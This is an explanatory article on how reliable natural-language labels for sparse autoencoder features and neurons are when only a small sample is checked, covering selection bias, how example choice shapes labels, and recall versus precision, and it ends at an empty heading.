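# How reliable are feature labels in interpretability when only a small sample of features is labelled?

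## Features, labels and the reason most features are never checked

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. A common method splits the network's internal activity into thousands or millions of parts, called features, and labels each one with a few words about what it responds to. Researchers then use the labels to describe the network, for instance to name the concepts that were active when a language model gave a certain answer. These descriptions are accurate only if the labels are, and people have checked very few of the labels.

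### From activations to a dictionary

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it turns every token into a list of numbers called activations. Trying to label the neurons behind these numbers one at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that no short label fits, because it responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

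To get around this problem, researchers looked at directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons, and a layer with 512 neurons can hold far more than 512 directions if each is active only occasionally. A feature is a direction, or sometimes a single neuron, that researchers treat as representing one thing.

The tool that finds the directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each list of activations x as a sum:

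x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_M(x)·d_M

Each d is the direction of one feature, each f(x) is how strongly that feature is active on the current token, and b is a constant. Training balances bringing the sum close to x against keeping almost all the f values at zero, so that a few features account for any one token. The full set of M features is the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts the model may really use. Earlier papers mostly use "feature" for both.

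This training doesn't refer to meaning, so each feature is identified only by a number. Feature 3,450 in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely responds to Arabic script, but someone had to look at where it fires to discover that.

A feature is live if it activates at least once on a stated amount of text and dead if it doesn't, so the number of dead features depends on how much text is used. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a study from OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues count a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without an activation. Bricken and colleagues used 100 million data points and found 168 dead features among 4,096. Another 292 fired on fewer than one data point in a million. The team excluded both groups, more than a tenth of the dictionary, from its analysis before rating any features.

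### One feature and its label

Take an invented feature, number 7,012 in some dictionary. Here are five short texts with the feature's strongest activation in each:

| Text | Most active token | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Rent rose to £950 a month. | £ | 8.2 |
| The court set a fine of €2,000. | € | 6.9 |
| A bowl of noodles costs ¥800. | ¥ | 6.5 |
| She paid 300 rupees for the tea. | rupees | 1.1 |
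| The € key is next to the 4. | none | 0 |

A person or a language model reading these texts might label the feature "currency symbols". Many papers call such a label an explanation, although it describes when the feature fires and doesn't explain why the network has it.

An interpretability rating is a separate judgement of how clearly anyone could describe the feature. It is usually a score, and a good score does not make a given label right. Someone who sees only the first text and twenty others from British newspapers may fairly give feature 7,012 top marks for clarity but wrongly label it "pound signs". Conversely, a feature that fires on a jumble of inputs can get a low rating but have an accurate label that lists them. In practice, ratings tend to mix clarity with label accuracy. The rubric of Bricken and colleagues, for example, gives a single score that covers both the rater's confidence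 in an explanation and how well the activations fit it.

### Two ways for a label to be wrong

Suppose feature 7,012 is active on 100 tokens in a text: 60 pound signs, 20 euro signs, 15 yen signs and 5 words such as "rupees". The text also contains five currency symbols with no amount beside them, like the euro key above, and the feature is inactive on those. Three candidate labels perform as follows.

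| Label | Tokens that fit the label | Of these, feature active on | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pound signs" | 60 | 60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| "currency symbols" | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "anything to do with money" | 1,000 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Recall is the share of a feature's activations that its label covers. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label on which the feature activates. A label that is too narrow lowers recall, and one that is too broad lowers precision.

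Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, write the two as conditional probabilities: recall is P(label fits | feature active), and precision is P(feature active | label fits). The names can look swapped at first. They make sense once one treats the label as a predictor and the feature as the thing to predict. (Bricken and colleagues start from the feature instead, and call the first quantity its specificity and the second its sensitivity, which has surely confused somebody.)

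In a very common kind of check, people look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and say whether the label describes them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this procedure measures only recall. A rater who sees the twenty texts that activate feature 7,012 most strongly, beside the label "anything to do with money", will say that the label fits all twenty. To discover that the label is too broad, somebody has to look at texts about money that do not activate the feature.

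Labels for real features can be too broad or too narrow. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covers every use of "stop" has poor precision but scores well on an automated test that favours recall. They expect such failures to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic first published in 2024, found a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that became known as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reader's notes, objects that the name comes from the feature's strongest examples and that the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the feature is active. If so, the label has high recall over strong activations but low recall over all activations.

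Arabic text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens of the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic-script feature is active. The label "Arabic script" therefore has a recall of about 0.81, which is high for something so rare. Its precision is imperfect because the feature did not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different feature fired instead.

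### Agreement is not correctness

Any procedure that produces labels or ratings is a measurement. It is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure.

Repeatability is necessary for a feature label to be valid, but it isn't sufficient. If every rater sees the same twenty snippets from British newspapers, they will all label feature 7,012 "pound signs". The procedure is then perfectly reliable, but the label still misses 40% of the activations. If each rater instead sees a different handful of snippets, and one writes "pound signs" while another writes "euro signs", the disagreement alone shows that no single label from this procedure deserves much trust. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests only whether automated scores are repeatable, and describes repeatability as a precondition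 for any claim of validity.

### The numbers

A common size for a dictionary is 131,072 features. Lieberum and colleagues released dictionaries of that width for three places in each of the 42 layers of the model Gemma 2 9B. That is more than 16 million features for one model at one width. Their main release holds over 30 million in all, though many probably overlap. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released similar dictionaries for the newer Gemma 3 models, with up to about a million features each. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary, for GPT-4, has 16 million features, of which 7% are dead. Templeton and colleagues' largest has 34 million, of which only 12 million were live, according to Gao and colleagues.

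Studies in which people rate features cover tens of features or a few hundred. Bricken and colleagues had one blinded rater, himself an author, score 162 features and neurons, and they say the number is small because the work is "labor intensive". More recent studies tend to use people to spot-check an automated method. Three annotators reviewed 30 features for *C²R* (2026), and two researchers rated 40 for *From Input to Output* (2026).

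A sample of 162 features from a dictionary of 131,072 is about one in 800, and a sample of 40 is about one in 3,300. If a careful rater needed five minutes per feature, the whole dictionary would take nearly 11,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. The dictionary covers one place in one layer of one model.

Using a language model to check labels makes it possible to check more features, but cost still limits the number. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues estimated that having a large model predict the activations of 100,000 features from their labels alone, on a single passage of 4,096 tokens, would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at the prices of the day. A fair test would need many passages. Automated studies therefore also sample features, and van der Ben and colleagues aimed for about 250 active features in each of their experiments.

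### No label, or a label that nobody has checked

When a paper rests on a small labelled subset, the rest of the dictionary can be in one of two quite different conditions.

Most features may have no labels at all. The researchers sampled a few hundred, described them, and left the rest identified only by number. We would like to know what the rest would look like if they were examined the same way, and in particular whether as large a share of them could be described.

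Sometimes a language model has already labelled every feature, and people have looked at only a few. Models write the labels because a dictionary can have millions of features, which makes it "infeasible for humans to manually interpret each one", as Paulo, Mallen and colleagues write in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025). *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the standard procedure, in which one model writes a description from texts that activate the feature, and another uses that description to predict where the feature will fire in new text. In its *fall update* of November 2025, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, announced new machine-written labels for many of the Gemma Scope dictionaries, including several with 131,000 features. Anyone using these labels would want to know how many are wrong,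 and which ones.

I think the second condition is more likely to mislead a casual user, and the wording makes it easy to miss.

Searching a fully labelled dictionary for "deception" returns a list of features, but the list doesn't show which labels a person has tested and which no one has ever read. An error rate measured on a few dozen other features gives, at best, the probability that these labels are right. When most features have no label, the same search returns little, and the risk is in generalizing from the labelled features, for instance by claiming that most features in the dictionary are interpretable because most of the labelled ones were.

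### Two levels of sampling

Both conditions involve sampling twice. Researchers first draw features from the dictionary, then, for each one, draw examples from a body of text, because a feature may fire on thousands of tokens and a labeller will see perhaps twenty.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes both steps unusually clearly. For each dictionary, the researchers select the 100 features that do the most damage when set to zero, and 100 random active features. For each feature, the labelling model receives up to ten of the strongest activating examples and five from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations. The researchers then test the label on separate articles, using up to 50 examples where the feature fires and 50 random examples where it does not.

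More work at one level does not correct mistakes at the other. If every example for feature 7,012 comes from British newspapers, its label will be wrong no matter how many other features the researchers label. Researchers who label only the features that fire most often may label each one excellently and still learn little about the rarer features they left out.

The levels also interact, since a feature that never fires in the chosen text cannot be labelled from it. Van der Ben and colleagues used 10,000 snippets of 32 tokens (320,000 tokens) from each body of text. A feature that fires on one token in a million has about a one-in-four chance of firing at all in that much text. To get about 250 active features, the researchers drew 300 candidates for the small model Pythia-160M and 2,000 for the larger Apertus-8B, whose features fire less often.

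## How the choice of features can make a labelled subset unrepresentative

Suppose a team labels 100 features from a dictionary of 131,072 and finds that 68 of the labels are good. Whether about 68% of labels for the whole dictionary would also be good depends on how the team chose the 100 features. Researchers often have sensible reasons for their choices, but most of these reasons are related to how easy a feature is to describe. This creates selection bias, which remains even if the team judged all 100 labels correctly.

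### From random draws to topic searches

The safest method is to draw features at random from a list, giving each the same chance. A feature's quality then has no influence on whether it gets a label, so the subset can be unrepresentative of the list only by chance. However, the subset represents only the features on that list, which is known as the sampling frame. For example, a random draw from the features that fired at least once on Wikipedia does not represent features that fire only on computer code.

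Researchers sometimes pick features because they look clear. Templeton and colleagues introduce their dictionaries with four features, including the Golden Gate Bridge one, that they selected for having straightforward interpretations. They say these four are not meant to be representative, and they analyse randomly sampled features separately. Their aim at that point was to show that interpretable features exist, and a handful of good examples is enough for that. The same examples provide almost no evidence about how common such features are, because selecting for clarity raises apparent quality about as much as any selection method could. Choosing the features with the best automated scores also raises apparent quality, and some of those scores will be high because of noise.

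Researchers who study one task usually label the features with the strongest effect on it. *Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders* (Molinari, Shao and colleagues, 2024) grouped companies by the features that were active when a language model read their annual reports. To find what held a group together, the researchers set one feature at a time to zero and measured how much the distances between the companies changed. They kept the smallest set of features that accounted for at least half of the total change. A language model described features from these sets and predicted where they would fire in new sentences. The researchers tested 1,000 features, under 1% of a dictionary of 131,072, and concluded that a small number of highly interpretable features could explain their groups.

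That supports their claim about the groups, but it's weak evidence about the other 99% of the dictionary. A feature that separates banks from oil companies probably responds to something that a reader of annual reports would recognise, so selecting features by effect probably raised the apparent quality of the labels here. It could lower the apparent quality elsewhere, because a feature that is active on nearly every token may have a large effect for that reason alone and be very hard to describe. To test whether selection raises or lowers apparent quality in a particular case, researchers can rate the features of a circuit (a group that together produces some behaviour) alongside random ones.

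Many studies keep only features within some band of activation frequency, often because a labeller needs enough examples. This biases the sample, but it is unclear whether it makes the full set of features look more or less interpretable than it is. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) describes a training method that produces features that fire more often and detect known concepts better, but it found no evidence that these features are easier to interpret. It also did not compare them directly with rarer, more strongly activating features. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports that almost none of the high-frequency features in a protein model were clearly interpretable. Labelling only frequent features in that model would therefore make the dictionary look less interpretable than it is.

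Searching for a topic selects features by the text of their labels, so it also returns features that were given that label wrongly. Suppose 20 features out of 131,072 really respond to deception. A labelling model correctly labels 16 of them, but also writes "deception" on one in 5,000 of the other features, which adds 26 more. The search returns 42 features, and only 16 of them (38%) have the right label, even if labels across the dictionary are excellent on average. The share of correct labels is lower for rarer topics. The results will still look good to the person searching, because they all have the label that person was looking for.

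Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they warn against inferring much from the existence of such features, since a model can represent the concept of lying without being able to lie, or be able to lie without doing so.

### The size of the error

An exact formula describes how misleading a labelled subset can be. Let R be 1 for a labelled feature and 0 for any other. Let Y be the quality of a feature's label or, if the feature is unlabelled, the quality its label would have if written by the same procedure. In the simplest case, Y is 1 for a good label and 0 for a bad one. The labelled fraction f is the average of R over the dictionary.

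Multiplying Y by R removes the unlabelled features, so the average quality in the subset is E[RY]/f, where E means the average over all the features in the dictionary. Subtracting the average quality in the dictionary gives

subset mean − dictionary mean = E[RY]/f − E[Y] = (E[RY] − f·E[Y])/f = Cov(R,Y)/f

The last step is the definition of covariance, since E[R] = f. Covariance is also the correlation ρ between R and Y multiplied by their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1−f)), because R only takes the values 0 and 1. Writing σ for the standard deviation of Y, the error becomes

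subset mean − dictionary mean = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derived this identity for surveys of people. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any subset, however it was chosen, as long as the recorded values of Y are correct. If raters score a feature more generously because they know why it was chosen, that labelling bias is an additional error that the identity doesn't include.

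If a team labels 100 of 131,072 features, and half of all the features would get a good label, then the labelled fraction f is about 0.00076, √((1 − f)/f) is about 36.2, and the standard deviation σ is 0.5. A correlation of 0.01 between being labelled and being able to get a good label gives an error of 0.01 × 36.2 × 0.5, or about 0.18. The team would expect to find 68 good labels among its 100 and might report a success rate of 68% when the true rate is 50%.

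A correlation of 0.01 matters when f is this small. R is 0 for nearly every feature, so it can't correlate strongly with whether a feature's label is good. Meng gives the limits for yes-or-no outcomes, and in this example the correlation can't exceed 0.028, which it reaches when all 100 labelled features are good. The limit also depends on the size of the dictionary, so a correlation that is harmless in one dictionary may be impossible in another. With 100 labelled features out of 34 million, for example, the correlation could not reach 0.002.

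It is easier to think about how much more likely a good feature was to be picked than a bad one. The figures below are for the same 100 features and true rate of 50%.

| Chance that a good feature is picked, relative to a bad one | Good labels expected in the subset | Correlation ρ |
|---|---|---|
| equal | 50% | 0 |
| 1.5 times | 60% | 0.006 |
| 2.1 times | 68% | 0.010 |
| 4 times | 80% | 0.017 |
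| only good features picked | 100% | 0.028 |

Someone who scrolls through a dictionary looking for interesting features could easily be four times as likely to stop at a clear one. A random draw also produces some correlation by chance, typically around 0.003 in this example, which gives an error of about 5 points. Meng converts a correlation into an effective sample size, the number of randomly drawn cases that would give an equally accurate estimate. At a correlation of 0.01, the team's 100 chosen features have an effective sample size of about eight.

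Labelling more features in the same way doesn't help much. If good features remain 2.1 times as likely to be picked, a team that labels 10,000 features will still find that about 68% are good. Random error will fall from about 5 percentage points to half a point, so the wrong answer will look far more certain. Meng's main example of this problem is the 2016 US presidential election, where he estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump and saying so in a survey. With that correlation, an estimate of Trump's vote share based on answers from 2.3 million people would be no better than one from a random sample of about 400.

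Nobody can calculate ρ from the labelled subset alone, because R is 1 for every feature in it. The calculation also requires information about other features or about how the selection worked.

In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates in the Presence of Label Selection*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) examined how far such knowledge can correct an estimate when doctors learn the true outcome for only some patients. They distinguish selection that is completely random, selection that depends on recorded traits, and selection that depends on the outcome itself. Choosing features from a frequency band is selection on a recorded trait, while choosing the clearest examples comes close to selection on the outcome.

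In one simulation, a diagnostic model detected 75% of positive cases. It appeared to detect 85% when easy cases were more likely to be included in the evaluation, and 63% when hard cases were. Weighting each case by one divided by its probability of selection brought both estimates back to 75%.

The same correction works for features if the researchers set the selection probabilities, for instance by drawing more of the rare features. It doesn't work if they browsed until a feature looked good, because nobody knows the probabilities. Weighting also can't correct for the absence of a kind of feature that had no chance of being selected.

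### Dead features and the denominator

Even a random sample of features can give a misleading percentage if it comes from only part of the dictionary. Researchers normally sample from live features. If 90% of the live features are interpretable and 40% of the dictionary is dead, then only 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the dictionary is interpretable. A reader who sees "90% of features" beside the full dictionary size is likely to apply the 90% to the whole dictionary and overestimate how many features are interpretable.

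The gap can be larger than that. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries and counted a feature as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The table applies an invented rate of 90% to the live features in each dictionary.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Interpretable features, if 90% of live ones are | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 0.9 million | 88% |
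| 4 million | 35% | 2.5 million | 59% |
| 34 million | 65% | 10.6 million | 32% |

The largest dictionary has by far the most interpretable features and by far the lowest share of them.

Leaving dead features out is right when the claim is about the model's activity. A dead feature adds nothing to the reconstructed activations, and it has no examples from which to write a label. Dead features are never among the features behind a particular answer, so they don't affect how far someone can trust the labels on those features.

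Sampling only live features is wrong when the claim is about the whole dictionary or the method that produced it. A training method that produced 100 interpretable features and left the other 130,972 dead would score 100% on live features. Anyone comparing two methods therefore needs the number of live features as well as the share of them that are interpretable.

Whether a feature counts as dead depends on how much text researchers test it on, so some of the features they exclude as dead are only rare. Excluding these features slightly biases the sample toward features that activate more often. A paper can avoid confusion by stating how many tokens it used, how many features passed, and whether its percentages are of all features or only those that passed.

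### A frequency band in a protein model

Jedryszek and Crook describe in unusual detail how a choice of features changed a result. They studied Boltz-1, an open-source model that predicts protein structure, using a dictionary of 2,048 features from the middle of its main network. The model's input is a chain of amino acids, called residues, instead of text.

Many features are unstable, meaning that no similar direction appears when the dictionary is retrained from a different random starting point. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of the features in a dictionary of about 131,000 were shared across different starting points. Even a perfect random sample therefore describes only one dictionary, and another run on the same model might produce a largely different set of features.

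Jedryszek and Crook first compared the most stable features with the least stable, matching the two groups on how often the features fired. Such matching is normally good practice because it keeps a difference in frequency from being mistaken for an effect of stability. They found no difference in interpretability. They attribute this to the matching, which had placed both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no feature is clearly interpretable. With so few interpretable features in either group, the comparison could hardly show whether stability matters.

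This explanation came after the results, but a separate test supports it. The researchers compared features from 21 layers with known biological annotations, without using a language model. Among features between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency, keeping only the stable ones nearly doubled the share that matched a known concept, but it made no difference among the most frequent fifth.

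They then drew 150 features from that lower range, 50 from each of three frequency bins of equal size. Removing features that fired almost everywhere or in too few proteins left 141. They ran an intruder test on each, in which a language model is given five short stretches of protein with some residues marked. In four of them, the feature fires on the marked residues. The fifth comes from a place where another feature peaks, and the model has to pick it out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The model is not given a description of the feature, so the test measures whether the examples share a recognisable pattern, not whether a label is right.

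A feature counted as interpretable if the model found the intruder in at least half of that feature's 24 to 54 trials. Of the 141 features, 17 (12%) passed. This threshold is strict, and 61 features (43%) would have passed one that only required a score significantly better than guessing. Both figures cover only a middle band of frequencies in one layer. The share for the whole dictionary could well be lower, because few high-frequency features seem to be interpretable. The researchers also warn that they chose this band knowing that stability helped there.

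The test may also have measured little beyond the identity of the marked amino acids. A simple rule that compared only which amino acids were marked found the intruder in 36% of all trials, slightly more than the language model's 34%. Of the 17 features that passed with the language model, 16 also passed with this rule. The language model may have missed features with a more complicated pattern.

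The researchers checked written descriptions of the 17 features separately. The amino acids named in the descriptions were right every time. The surrounding context, such as a site where the protein binds zinc, was correct in 11 of the 16 cases they could test.

The researchers tested both stable and unstable features, so their results show how testing only the stable ones would have changed the estimate. Seventeen features met the cutoff for stability, coincidentally the same number as passed the interpretability test, and nine did both. A study of the stable features alone would therefore have reported a rate of 53% instead of 12%. In Meng's formula, that 41-point gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.46 between being stable and passing. Selecting stable features makes it possible to find interpretable ones with fewer evaluations, about two per success compared with about eight for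 the full panel, but it is a poor way to estimate how common interpretable features are.

The stable features also gave a distorted picture of what the interpretable ones respond to. Seven of the 17 passing features responded at least weakly to a particular amino acid in many settings, and the stability cutoff kept six of them. The other ten responded to their amino acid only in narrow contexts, and the cutoff kept three. It discarded all the passing features that detect zinc-binding sites and one that detects a short sequence motif in enzymes called kinases.

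## How the examples shown to the labeller shape the label

Even when researchers choose features at random, each label depends partly on how they pick the example activations they show the labeller. The label can only describe what those examples have in common.

Suppose feature 7,012, the hypothetical currency feature, has 100 activations. The strongest are on pound signs, and 5 weak ones are on words such as "rupees". A labeller who is given the 20 strongest activations sees only pound signs and writes "pound signs", which is too narrow.

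Twenty activations drawn at random would almost certainly include a euro sign, and about two times in three they would also include a word like "rupees". A labeller who treats the odd word as noise would write "currency symbols", which is nearly right, but one who tries to cover every example would write "anything to do with money", which is far too broad. Spreading the examples out therefore makes the nearly right label possible, but also makes the overly broad one more likely.

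### Strong examples and spread-out examples

Paulo and colleagues tested how the choice of examples affects labels for more than 500 features from dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. A language model wrote each label from 40 examples of 32 tokens each. The researchers chose only the examples with the strongest activations, sampled at random from all activations, or took a fixed number from each band of activation strength. They then tested each label on 100 texts where the feature fires, with ten from each decile of activation strength, and on 100 texts where it does not.

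The table gives the median of three automated scores. In detection, a model reads the label and picks out the texts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether marked words fit the label. Embedding scoring turns the label and the texts into lists of numbers and ranks the texts by their similarity to the label.

| Examples shown to the labelling model | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
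|---|---|---|---|
| strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| fixed number from each band | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| none (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

These differences are small compared with the variation between features, the middle half of which spans nearly 20 points on fuzzing. Labels written from the strongest examples also get higher embedding scores. Showing the model 40 examples instead of 10 raised the median fuzzing score by three points, about as much as spreading the examples out did.

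Labels written from the strongest examples were better at rejecting texts where the feature is inactive, but worse at recognising its weaker activations. Labels written from spread-out examples also did worse on weak activations than on strong ones, but the drop was smaller. The medians obscure this pattern, and Paulo and colleagues point out that a test using only strong activations would not have revealed it. A label written from the strongest examples will therefore get an inflated score if it is tested only on similar examples.

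For individual features, the choice of examples can matter a great deal, and the strongest examples can give a better or worse label than other examples. Given the strongest examples of one feature, the model described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given spread-out examples, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the fuzzing score rose from 0.80 to 0.95. For a second feature, the strongest examples gave a label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while random examples gave a vague label about words near prepositions and articles that scored 0.57, barely better than a random label.

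### The Golden Gate Bridge dispute

The best-known label based on strong activations is "Golden Gate Bridge", given to a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to this label and gives a rough estimate, read from a graph, that it fits less than 10% of the feature's activations. The paper compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", which is accurate in extreme cases but otherwise misleading.

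If a label fits a feature only at high activations, whether that matters depends on how the feature is used. The label is adequate for someone who forces a "bridge" feature to a very high value to make the model talk about the bridge. It is a problem for someone who wants to use a "code error" feature as an alarm, if that feature also fires weakly on many things that are not errors. A low threshold would then cause false alarms, and a high one would miss real errors.

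In the discussion below the notes, a commenter argues that strong activations deserve more attention because removing them harms the model's predictions more than removing weak ones does. The commenter suggests weighting each activation by its strength when judging a label. For feature 7,012, the five words are 5% of the activations but less than 1% of the total strength, so leaving them out of the label would barely lower its weighted recall. The weighting can change the verdict on a label. If a tenth of a feature's activations are ten times as strong as the rest, a label that covers only those has a recall of 0.10 by count and 0.53 by strength.

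The commenter cites no measurement and concedes that weak activations also matter, since other computations in the model may use them. Each may have little effect, but there can be many of them. A label that included its range, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge, above half the maximum activation", would address much of the objection and make it clear that nobody has described the activations below that range.

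The notes also propose an easy way to test precision by searching a body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and counting how often the feature fires on it.

### Labels that change with the text

Drawing examples from the whole range of activation strengths doesn't help if all the text comes from one kind of source. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much a label can depend on the source. The researchers studied the 768 neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, by looking at the sentences that activated each neuron most strongly.

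The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed by source. Among Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were historical statements that began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of a coat or a briefcase. A labeller shown only one of these sources would have had a clear and confident answer.

To find out how common this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences from four sources. Some sets contained the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, some the top sentences for a random direction, and some random sentences. The annotators did not know which kind of set they were judging. Two people judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. Across the four sources, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

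Annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets of top ten sentences for random directions, about as often as for neurons. A clear theme in the top ten is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the themes largely to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest in any direction often come from the same region and so share a topic. Sentences from each source also occupy their own region, so the topic for a given direction changes from one source to the next. Some patterns may have come from the annotators, who differed widely in how readily they saw one.

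The study used whole sentences and neurons in an old model. Sparse autoencoder features are designed not to fire on most text, so their labels may depend less on the source of the text, but the experiment did not test this. Paulo and colleagues compared two large text collections and found that labels scored about equally well with either, though this does not show that a feature got the same label from both. The choice of text also affected which features they could label. In 10 million tokens, 15% of the features in one dictionary never fired on the first collection, compared with 1% on the second, which was closer to the dictionary's training data.

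### Checks that cannot detect a broad label

Later checks often miss the errors caused by a bad choice of examples, because most human studies measure only recall. Measuring only recall saves a lot of work, since nobody has to judge the inputs where the feature is inactive, which are nearly all inputs for a rare feature.

Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on pictures of pets. Given pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it fires only on the dogs and the cat. Neither recall nor precision alone identifies "pet" as the right label, because "animal" also has perfect recall, and "dog" and "cat" also have perfect precision.

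Intersection over union (IoU) is one score that does identify the correct label. It is the number of inputs where the label fits and the feature fires, divided by the number where at least one of the two is true. Only "pet" has an IoU of 1. For feature 7,012, the IoU is 0.60 for "pound signs", 0.90 for "currency symbols" and 0.10 for "anything to do with money".

Oikarinen and colleagues tested which scores are trustworthy in general by deliberately damaging correct labels. Their Missing Labels Test removed the marks from about half of the inputs marked as fitting the label, which imitates a label that is too narrow. Their Extra Labels Test marked random additional inputs until about twice as many were marked, which imitates a label that is too broad. A good score should fall in both cases. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons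 in every version of the tests. They used real neurons from vision and language models, as well as simulated neurons that matched a concept exactly.

The table shows how often some of the scores fell for real neurons.

| Score | Fell when half the labels were missing | Fell when the labels doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |
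| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | fails |

Five of the 18 scores passed: IoU, correlation, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

Most of the failures occur because features fire rarely. If a feature fires on one token in 10,000, a label that covers twice as many tokens as it should is still 99.99% accurate across all tokens.

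A good score must pass both tests, but passing them is not enough. Cosine similarity passes both but is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used neurons whose function they already knew to measure how well each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, while recall reached 0.67.

Correlation loses this advantage when half the test inputs are the strongest activations and the other half are random, a mix that early automated tests commonly used. Suppose the text containing feature 7,012 is a million tokens long. The label "anything to do with money" is wrong about 900 of those tokens, so a draw of 25 random tokens has only about a 2% chance of including one of them, and the score will rarely reflect the error. A fair test needs far more random inputs or a better way of choosing them, such as importance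 sampling.

### Confident explanations of neurons

This kind of scoring had already produced misleading results in 2023. Researchers at OpenAI had used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations, then correlating the predictions with the real activations. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored 0.8 or more, the top 0.6%.

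For each explanation, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. Precision was the share of these sentences that activated the neuron. For recall, the researchers searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and had the model judge whether the explanation covered them. They checked the test sentences by hand and excluded the bad ones.

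Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. The neuron labelled "days of the week" did not activate on a sentence about Thursday but did activate on one about Philadelphia. The explanations had an F1 of 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons, so they did contain information. Among these 300, a higher GPT-4 score was not associated with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1), although the narrow range of scores made a strong correlation unlikely.

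Huang and colleagues explain how a poor explanation can get a high score. The GPT-4 test scored each explanation on five snippets with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If each year counts equally, half of the explanation's predictions are wrong. But the error shows up only if one of the five random snippets contains "2001", which is very unlikely.

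Their own precision figure comes from a list of words that fit the explanation, so a rare word counts as much as a common one, and precision on ordinary text could be higher or lower. They also counted any activation above zero, however weak. People who care mainly about strong activations would consider this too strict.

A second experiment tested whether the neurons had the effects their explanations suggested. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues made swaps like this in tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, using groups of neurons chosen by their explanation scores. On most tasks, the chosen neurons had about as much effect as random ones. Those chosen for numbers had more effect than random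 ones, but much less than neurons picked by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words.

A label can be right about when a neuron fires even if the model hardly uses that neuron for the task, so the second result does not by itself prove the explanations wrong. Both experiments concern single neurons in a small model, explained by a method that researchers have since changed. The error rates do not carry over to sparse autoencoder features, but the experiments do show that even the best-scoring labels can be inaccurate when the score can't detect breadth.

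### Features that stay silent on matching texts

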